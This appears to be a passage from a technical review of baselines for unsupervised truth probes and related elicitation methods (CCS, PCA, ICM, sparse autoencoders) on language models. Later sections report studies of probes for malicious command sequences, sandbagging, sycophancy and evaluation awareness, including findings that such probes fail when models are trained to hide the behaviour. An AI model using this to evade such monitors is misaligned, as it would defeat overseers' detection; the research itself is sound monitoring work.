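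The evidence that implied opinions distract probes is thin, however. The instruction-tuned T5 was accurate on both groups of texts. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS remained accurate. They also found that stated opinions distracted probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion, but CCS averaged only 56 per cent accuracy on the true sentiment, so most of these probes tracked neither.

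### The wording of the prompt

A probe's accuracy can also change with the wording of the prompt, even when nobody has planted a feature. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asks whether an answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt adds instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt attributes these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did worst with the default prompt, especially PCA and k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the other models.

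Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements.

| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Logistic regression scores the same with every prompt, which suggests that the activations contain about the same amount of linear information about truth in each case. The prompt changes how easily an unsupervised search finds that information. A researcher who knows the answers can pick the best prompt, but Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to choose one without them.

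Instructions to be careful may help the methods by making truth more prominent, but the methods' success then depends on the prompt as well as on the search. It is also unclear whose knowledge the probe has found, since a prompt about a careful professor may lead the model to represent what the professor would say.

### Generalisation to negated statements

A probe trained on labelled data can still learn a substitute for truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested the probes on subjects left out of training and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

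| Test statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41 |
| Negated facts, with more training data | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 |
| Negated statements about companies | 43–56 |
| Negated company statements, with more training data | 57–63 |

The additional training data included the original, unnegated statements and labelled negations from the other subject, but accuracy on negated statements remained far below accuracy on unnegated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally.

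A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts, while one that had learned truth would stay near 82 per cent. The observed scores of 37 to 41 per cent lie between these, so the probes were partly sensitive to negation. Choosing the sign separately on the negated facts would have hidden the problem by turning 37 per cent into 63.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, found that it sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot identify truth. Supervised probes may be able to avoid the negation failure. *Truth is Universal*, which addresses this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

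Negation is one case of a broader requirement that a probe's judgements be coherent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests this by placing affirmed or negated premises before a hypothesis, on the grounds that incoherent truth values cannot represent a model's beliefs. A probe can pass this test without tracking the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many other people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. Those beliefs can be just as coherent as the model's own knowledge.

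### Removing the distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation, which changes only how the training activations are centred. It averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels anything that takes opposite values in the two texts, including truth, but keeps what they share, such as "Banana". A clustering algorithm groups these averages. Within each group, the method subtracts the "Yes" mean from the "Yes" activations and the "No" mean from the "No" activations.

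In the "Banana" experiment, a successful clustering puts all the "Banana" questions in one group. Within that group, the misleading combination has the same value for every text that says "positive", so subtracting the mean removes it. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because some of those texts are true and others are false.

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B with 50 fits per condition, using a different pair of random words in each dataset.

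| Planted feature | CCS, usual (%) | CCS, clustered (%) | PCA, usual (%) | PCA, clustered (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation closes 59 per cent of the gap between CCS and logistic regression when random words are planted in the prompts. When Alice's opinion is planted instead, normalisation helps CCS a great deal but leaves PCA almost unchanged. It makes no real difference on CommonClaim, where the prompts contain no planted feature to remove.

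The table has no random probe, but one would score the same in both conditions, because it involves no training and Laurito and colleagues centred the test activations in the usual way in both. The 24-point gain for CCS with random words therefore comes from a better choice of direction. How far 77 per cent exceeds the random score is unknown.

Cluster normalisation works best when the unwanted feature divides the questions into clear groups. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate the model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates. Canavan and colleagues later tried it on grade-school mathematics problems that included a hint about a professor's answer, and found that it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

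### Stress tests with less artificial features

Canavan and colleagues included a random probe throughout their tests of unsupervised methods. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization with a probe trained on labelled number comparisons. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the better one. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution shifted most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense shifted them by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is simply the most salient of these features.

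The comparison uses the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified problems. This gives CCS a small advantage over the random probe, which might do better at another layer.

Other datasets contained competing features from the start. On the fact-checking dataset LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning. These ensembles did not help on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method agreed with the toxicity labels at least about as well as with the labels for sexual explicitness. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly reuses the model's own answers as examples. Prompting methods also failed on these datasets, so the problem is not limited to probes.

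#### Malicious commands

Canavan and colleagues imitated the search for rare attacks using Ctrl-Z, a dataset of ten-command sequences that are either safe or end in running malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. CCS could reach 0.75 on the 8B model with balanced training data.

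The limit of 0.75 also applies to the random probe, whose results the paper gives only in a chart. The probe's AUROC does not depend on the balance of the training data, because normalisation shifts all of its scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

In their blog post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers note that unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, and they blame salient features such as answer length. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did at least about as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but they did much worse when trained only on correct solutions.

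Ctrl-Z also contains a feature that could make a probe look better than it is. In 58 per cent of the safe sequences, a weaker model wrote at least one command, but it wrote none of the commands in the malicious sequences. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58 per cent of the time and tie otherwise, for an AUROC of

$$0.58 + \tfrac12 \times 0.42 = 0.79$$

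This is above the 0.75 that most methods failed to exceed, even though the probe would not be detecting malware itself. There is no evidence that any tested probe worked this way, but an AUROC against the safety labels cannot rule it out.

#### Questions without a correct answer

A third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions. If $G$ denotes the scores on mathematics and $P$ those on politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure of relative confidence is

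$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The metric approaches 1 when the political scores cluster in the middle and equals 0.5 when the two sets have the same distribution. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, so their scores were nearly as confident for opinions as for arithmetic. Some of these methods still had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

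The low values have different causes. Some methods, including CCS, separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false. If the two groups each have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart, the measure falls to 0.25. The prompting method that reuses its own answers ended up classifying all politically liberal statements as correct.

#### Ensembles of random probes

The ensembles of random probes that Canavan and colleagues built are trained linear probes, not untrained baselines, because each is a weighted sum of linear probes and the weights come from data.

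Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This aligns the probes with one another, so what they share adds up and their differences partly cancel. In the idealised Gaussian model, where truth accounts for a tenth of the variance in 1,024 dimensions, a single random probe averages 60 per cent accuracy. If consensus aligned 128 of them with truth, the accuracy of their sum would exceed 99 per cent.

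If another feature is more salient than truth, the same procedure aligns the probes with that feature and produces an accurate detector of it. Weighting each probe by its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons instead favours directions that track truth on at least one task. Both kinds of ensemble sometimes did better than single probes, but neither was reliable across the tests.

### Scoring probes against the rival feature

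Researchers should therefore score each probe's answers against both the truth and any rival feature that might explain the result, such as Alice's opinion. They should compute both scores for the random probe too.

The two scores differ only because of the questions on which truth and the rival disagree. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which they agree, and let $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ be the probe's accuracy, measured against the truth, where they agree and where they disagree. Then

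$$A_{\text{truth}} = q\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{diff}}$$

$$A_{\text{rival}} = q\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,(1 - A_{\text{diff}})$$

The truth score minus the rival score is therefore $(1-q)(2A_{\text{diff}} - 1)$. If the features agree on 95 per cent of questions, this gap cannot exceed 5 points, so $A_{\text{diff}}$ is much more informative than the two overall scores. The following invented example uses $q = 0.8$.

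| Probe | Truth (%) | Rival (%) | Truth, where they agree (%) | Truth, where they disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 90 | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Tracks the rival | 77 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Random, average | 65 | 67 | 70 | 45 |

Both trained probes beat the random average on truth, by 25 and 12 points, but only one is useful when the features disagree. Each probe must keep the same sign throughout, because choosing it again for the last column would turn 5 per cent into 95 and make the probe that tracks the rival feature look better. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the experiment on Alice's implied opinion by using only texts that were not about companies to choose the sign.

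Scoring random probes against both the truth and the rival feature helps explain why a method fails. If random probes agree with the rival more often than with the truth, the rival is probably more salient, and CCS or PCA may well select it. If random probes agree more often with the truth but the trained probe agrees more often with the rival, the problem is in how the method searches for a probe.

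Researchers can score a probe only against a rival they have thought of, and they may not think of "answer length" or "written by a weaker model". But they rarely need to know the truth to label the rival. Anyone can record what Alice said or count the words in an answer. Researchers can therefore measure a probe's agreement with the rival even on questions nobody can answer, where they cannot measure its accuracy.

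## Random labels, random features and untrained models as baselines for other methods

A random probe reads the activations along a random direction. Researchers can also randomise the labels in a prompt, the labels they use to train a probe, the features they extract from the activations, or the model's weights, and each choice tests a different claim.

| What is random | Baseline | Claim that a high baseline score undermines |
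|---|---|---|
| Direction of the probe | Random probe | Training the probe explains its accuracy |
| Labels in a prompt | Examples with random labels | Correct examples taught the model the task |
| Labels used to train a probe | Control task | The accuracy reflects the activations and not the probe's ability to memorise |
| Features | Random dictionary | The learned features explain the score |
| Weights of the model | Untrained model | The model acquired the information in training |

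A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a trained probe beats random directions but scores just as well on an untrained model, the search for a direction worked, but what the probe found did not come from the model's training.

### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), an unsupervised elicitation method that does not require a probe. ICM has a model label a dataset without using any correct answers. The labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning the same model.

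ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $D_{-i}$ contains all the labelled examples except the $i$-th, and these are in the model's prompt when it predicts $y_i$. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognise, such as "true if the arithmetic is right". Labelling everything "true" would also make each label easy to predict, so the second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms.

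The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label with the higher probability under the model given the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions. The search keeps the new label if $U$ rises, and keeps it with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$ if $U$ falls by $\delta$. $T$ shrinks over time, so the search becomes less likely to accept a worse set.

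Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks: judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, with CCS for comparison.

| Dataset | Benchmark or human labels (%) | ICM labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) | CCS probe (%) |
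|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The first column uses correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca, it uses one human annotator's judgement per example, whereas the test labels are the majority vote of four people.

The CCS scores are for the best layer and the better sign, which favours CCS. But CCS uses one linear direction in a fixed model, while fine-tuning adapts the model to the task. The gap between the columns therefore reflects differences in both the labels and what is trained.

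Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models just tolerate wrong labels. They randomly flipped correct labels until the set was as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels still worked substantially better as examples in a prompt, probably because their mistakes, unlike random ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. This result rules out noise tolerance as the whole explanation, but any labels that the model produces itself might have the same advantage. Showing that ICM's search matters would require ICM to outperform labels that the model produces without it.

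### Simpler methods on the same datasets

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues made that comparison in January 2026. (Fabien Roger, who reported the high scores of random probes in 2023, co-wrote both studies.) They identified five components that could explain ICM's performance and built simple methods from four of them: examples with random labels, enforced consistency, bootstrapping, and a preference for confident predictions. They left out the fifth, mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

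#### Examples with random labels

A few-shot prompt shows the model some labelled examples before the question. If the labels are random, the examples still show the format, the kind of question and the possible answers, but not which answers are right.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of that achieved with correct labels. Four randomly labelled examples improved on zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded about 61 per cent with random labels, which implies a zero-shot accuracy of about 51 per cent, while 16 correctly labelled examples reached about 68 per cent. Most of the gain from correctly labelled examples on GSM8K, about 10 of 17 points, therefore did not depend on the labels being correct.

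Random labels do not always help. On a fourth task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, they lowered accuracy well below the zero-shot level.

The Alpaca result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that ICM labels outperform randomly flipped ones. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Wen and colleagues filled the prompt with as many examples as would fit, 160 for Alpaca, so the model had more opportunity to pick up a pattern from the labels or to be confused by the lack of one. The two groups also used different prompt formats.

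#### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping feeds a model's predictions back to it as labels. Shrivastava and colleagues first collected zero-shot predictions, then used them as labels in eight-example prompts to get new predictions. They used these new predictions as labels in longer prompts, with 128 examples for the prompting results and 32 for generating fine-tuning data.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy improved much only after two or more rounds, and on Alpaca, random labels already performed well enough to leave little room for improvement. For the blog posts, one round was enough to match correct labels. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. Results were similar whether the starting predictions were zero-shot or made with random examples.

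A variant of bootstrapping kept only the 64 most confident "true" predictions and the 64 most confident "false" ones from each batch of 512. This imitates a possible benefit of ICM, which may label easy examples first. The variant helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

#### Enforced consistency

The last component uses logical relations between examples. If two solutions to the same problem give different answers, at most one can be right, so the method labels only the one with higher confidence "true". Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

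The gain resembles the effect of contrast pairs, because comparing two candidates removes some of the noise in judging each alone. Suppose a model judges single solutions correctly 70 per cent of the time and its errors come from independent, normally distributed noise. If only one of two solutions is right, the right one scores higher 77 per cent of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues applied the rule only to the training data, since a user with one answer to check has nothing to compare it with.

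On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule reveals part of the answer. The dataset lists several responses to each question, and more than one can be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, both studies treated a set of labels as consistent when any two responses shared a label if and only if their correct labels matched. Checking this requires the correct labels. A question with five responses has 32 possible labellings, but only two are consistent, the correct one and its opposite. The model only has to choose between these two, which is sign resolution for a single question.

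That choice is much easier than judging each response separately. If the model judges each response correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently, then the majority of its five judgements gives the right labelling 84 per cent of the time. This leak may therefore explain some of the accuracy on TruthfulQA of ICM and of the simple methods that enforce consistency.

### How far the comparison counts against ICM

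The simple methods score high on these datasets without ICM's search. This does not rule out a benefit from the search, because Shrivastava and colleagues took the ICM scores from the original paper and could not run the two approaches side by side.

They tried to reproduce ICM with its published code and confirmed their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 per cent and then fell to about 60. They would have needed correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked and stop the search there. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

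The prompts also differed, as those in the ICM code ended with a space. A Llama model's vocabulary attaches a space to the front of the next word, so after a trailing space the model tends to predict a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels more, so the published ICM scores may be lower than ICM would achieve without the space. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 per cent accuracy for zero-shot prompting and 78 for correct labels, compared with about 65 and 80 in the original study. The gap that an unsupervised method could close shrank from 15 points to 3, possibly in part because of the prompt.

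The upper reference was also low. Wen and colleagues used two or three thousand labelled training examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, less than a tenth of those available, so matching "correct labels" on these benchmarks means matching only that many. Fine-tuning on all the correct labels gained about 10 points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing from the additional unlabelled examples, and some fell to 50–55 per cent when the model repeatedly relabelled its own training data. Nobody has reported how ICM performs on the full training sets.

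The simple methods need less computation. Each step of ICM requires the model to predict every label collected so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 predictions, which took hours on four Nvidia H200 processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and its average score matched that of an assistant trained with them. They used a faster variant of ICM that is closer to the simple methods than the original. The variant starts from the model's own labels, fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest, then resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. This is essentially bootstrapping with enforced consistency, except that it uses fine-tuning instead of prompts. It has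 no step that rejects a label for lowering $U$.

All of these methods depend on the target concept being salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that preference. The simple methods were also tested under favourable conditions, with roughly balanced data and no feature more salient than the truth. They do worse on the harder datasets that Canavan and colleagues built.

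#### A probe based on the same idea

Shrivastava and colleagues also applied mutual predictability to activations. Labels are mutually predictable for a linear probe if a probe trained on the other examples confidently predicts each one. This criterion favours groups with a wide gap between them, as does the confidence term of CCS. The resulting probe did about as well as CCS and often came close to the supervised ceiling. Bugs affected other methods in this experiment, so it provides no reliable comparison with PCA. It also had no random probe, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the data format.

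### Control tasks and the capacity to memorise

Random training labels address an older worry that a supervised probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb". *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to assign a random label to each distinct word in the vocabulary and then relabel the whole dataset accordingly. If "walk" gets the label "adverb", every occurrence of "walk" is labelled an adverb in both training and test data.

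A probe can learn a control task only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that, on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

The control relies on the premise that random labels are unrelated to the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this premise after testing a prompt-based probe, which scored 94.3 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 74.5 per cent on random ones. The probe ranked last in selectivity among those tested, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the control task still requires a probe to recognise each word, and activations contain a lot of information about word identity. A high control score can therefore reflect that information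 as well as the probe's capacity.

Giving each question a random label would be an uninformative control for truth probes. The test questions are normally new, so nothing memorised in training would carry over, and every probe would score about 50 per cent. The control becomes useful when some property recurs across training and test data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes exceeded this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B,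 a gap that position alone cannot explain.

### Untrained models

Running a truth probe on a model with randomised weights tests whether the information the probe uses came from training. An untrained language model has no information about whether cats are mammals, so if a probe on its activations scores well above chance on new questions, the answers must be predictable from the wording of the texts.

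In work on grammar, untrained models often scored nearly as well as trained ones, and some researchers concluded that the probes were learning the task by themselves. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found another cause in the datasets. In one dataset of named entities, 87 per cent of the test items also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a probe could classify them from memory. They removed such items from 17 datasets and compared trained encoders (models that turn each word into a vector) with untrained versions of them.

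The table shows linear probes on the encoder BERT. The accuracies on the full test sets follow from the published relative drops.

| Task | Trained, full test (%) | Untrained, full test (%) | Trained, filtered (%) | Untrained, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (web text) | 94 | 63 | 80 | 26 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 97 | 83 | 88 | 54 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 69 | 66 | 64 | 63 |

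Filtering increases the trained encoder's advantage on named entities from 14 to 34 points. The gap had looked smaller because both encoders scored points on the same memorised items, which raised the random baseline. For grammatical links, linear probes on the two encoders still score almost the same after filtering, although a small neural network on the same activations scores 87 per cent with the trained encoder and 80 with the untrained one.

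Even a wide gap in probe accuracy between a trained model and an untrained one doesn't show what the trained model represents. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that a probe can often predict a word's neighbours from BERT's vector for that word. At the best layer, it named the next word correctly 62 per cent of the time and the previous word 51 per cent of the time. A probe trained to predict grammar might therefore work it out from the neighbouring words, even if the model itself represents no grammar.

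Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no baseline of this kind can settle what a representation contains. The ideal baseline would differ from the trained representation only in the structure being tested, and building it would require already understanding the representation. An untrained model lacks grammar, but it may also preserve less information about neighbouring words, and either deficit could lower its score. They prefer to conclude only that a representation contains features that make a task easier or harder to learn. The same limit applies to truth probes. If a probe scores higher on a trained model than on an untrained one, training made the labels easier to predict, but the model could have learned either the facts or what people commonly write.

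### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders are another unsupervised way to find meaningful directions in activations. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction represents a recognisable concept. Recent studies have compared them with logistic regression and random features.

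Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets. One used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other used the activations of up to 128 sparse autoencoder latents. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Including the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test score under ordinary conditions and brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced.

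A weak baseline could have led to the opposite conclusion. When both kinds of probe read only the last position in the text, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Its win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when it used the maximum strength of each direction across the whole text, but the ordinary probe still read only the last position. When the ordinary probe was also given a learned way to combine positions, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from the difference in input.

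Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced parts of the autoencoder with random values. In one version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trains. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction can move but must keep its cosine similarity with its starting value at or above 0.8. The study reports that these baselines nearly match full training on three common measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model can describe what a direction responds to, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying concepts from single directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

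The soft-frozen version is much less random than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the Gaussian model used earlier for truth probes, a cosine of 0.22 was enough for 99 per cent accuracy. Fully frozen directions match the trained autoencoder on concept classification at some settings, but they score between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for full training. They also reconstruct less of the variance in the activations, 58 per cent compared with 85 per cent.

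Chance partly explains the strong result on concept classification, as Korznikov and colleagues also note, because some of tens of thousands of directions will match a concept by accident. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions, and the test uses labels to choose the best one. In the Gaussian model with truth at a tenth of the variance, an average random direction scores 60 per cent, but the best of 73,728 scores about 93 per cent. The right baseline for a method that makes such a choice is an equally large random dictionary with the same selection procedure, since a single random probe would be far too weak.

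Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points to a similar problem with the measures, using untrained models as the baseline.

### Text as a baseline

All of these controls could miss a probe that detects words in the input. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder direction that separated human-written from AI-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

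*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measures how much probes for harmful behaviours, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, depend on text that reveals the behaviour, such as instructions in the prompt or the model's written reasoning. Removing this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

Removing text also changes the input, which could harm a probe for other reasons. The researchers therefore trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

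Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, probes meant to detect whether a model represents being tested responded mostly to benchmark-style formatting. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A score that far below 0.5 means the edited texts still differed systematically, but in a way that made the probes rank them backwards.

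These results support adding a baseline that does not use the activations, such as a logistic regression on word counts. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The baseline should be simple, because a large language model given the same text could answer using facts learned in training. On balanced "Yes" and "No" contrast pairs, word counts give a linear classifier little information about which answers are correct. The baseline is more informative for datasets of written solutions or command sequences, where correct and incorrect items can differ in length, style or vocabulary.

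## How to run and report the comparison

An unsupervised probe needs other baselines besides a word-count classifier, and how researchers run each one affects the result. If they compare the best of ten trained probes with an average random probe, selecting the best one can by itself produce a gain of 20 percentage points.

### The comparison step by step

The method under test and the random probes should differ only in how they choose a direction. With contrast pairs and linear probes, a researcher can ensure this as follows.

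1. Compute the activations once, at one layer and one position, and normalise them once. Give every probe the same stored vectors.
2. Set aside some labelled questions for choosing signs and settings. Use the test questions only for the final scores.
3. Draw about 1,000 random directions, resolve their signs by the same rule as for the trained method, and keep all the scores.
4. Train the method from at least ten seeds. Report the mean, the spread, and the share of random draws that score below the mean (its percentile).
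5. Run a simpler unsupervised method, such as the PCA probe.
6. Train a logistic regression on correct labels from the test distribution as the supervised ceiling.
7. Train another on labels that people could supply in practice, such as those for easier questions.
8. Score the model's own zero-shot output on the same test questions.

The normalisation in the first step varies between studies. Burns and colleagues subtract group means, whereas Mallen and colleagues use LEACE to remove all linear information about which answer ends the text. Either can work if the random probes are normalised the same way. Logistic regression can also have an advantage because many studies give it both activations of a pair side by side, which doubles its number of weights. *Truth-value judgment in language models* avoids this by training logistic regression on the difference between the two activations, without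 a constant. CCS and PCA probes also produce their answers in this form.

The number of random draws matters most when truth is salient. In the idealised case where random accuracies are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, their standard deviation is 14.4 points, so the average of ten draws has a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 for 1,000 draws. More draws also give a more precise estimate of the trained method's percentile. If none of 1,000 draws beats the trained method, the true share of random directions that would is probably below 0.3 per cent. Scoring 1,000 directions on 400 questions with 4,096-entry activations takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, which a laptop can handle easily.

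The percentile adds information to the mean. In the same idealised case, a score of 95 per cent is 20 points above the random mean, but one random draw in ten scores higher.

Zero-shot output also needs a careful prompt, because a poor one makes it easy to beat. Burns and colleagues ran DeBERTa on product reviews with the answer placed in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the end would be uninformative. CCS reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and calibrated zero-shot output reached 71.6 per cent. The test shows, as intended, that CCS can work when outputs are poor, but the 22-point difference does not measure what CCS adds to a well-prompted model. Their main experiments average over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset. Mean accuracy does not show that CCS was more consistent across prompts, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated output.

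### Labels behind an unsupervised score

Labels can improve a method's score even if it trains without them. The following table lists five choices that can involve labels.

| Choice | How labels can enter | Alternative without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Score the test predictions both ways and keep the better result | Use logical relations between statements |
| Layer | Choose the layer with the highest accuracy | Fix the layer in advance |
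| Prompt | Choose the prompt with the highest accuracy | Average over all prompts |
| Seed | Keep the most accurate run | Keep the run with the lowest unsupervised loss |
| Stopping point | Stop when accuracy peaks | Fix the number of training steps |

Published studies differ in which of these choices use labels. Burns and colleagues used the loss to choose the seed and to decide whether to read T5, UnifiedQA and T0 at the encoder or the decoder. But in their experiments with very few training pairs, they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels to identify. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified mathematics problems. Laurito and colleagues chose a layer three quarters of the way through Mistral-7B, after preliminary experiments in which probes on layers between 50% and 90% of the model's depth were more accurate.

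Choosing a probe by its loss requires no labels but can favour the wrong probe. In Fry and colleagues' experiments with UnifiedQA on BoolQ, the encoder probe was more confident than the decoder probe but far less accurate.

Researchers also use labels before they train a probe. Balancing a dataset requires the correct answers, and calibrated zero-shot prompting assumes that the data are balanced. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on a labelled entailment dataset to get usable zero-shot answers, and tested CCS on the same fine-tuned models. They did not train the probe on those labels, but the fine-tuning may have made truth more salient in the activations.

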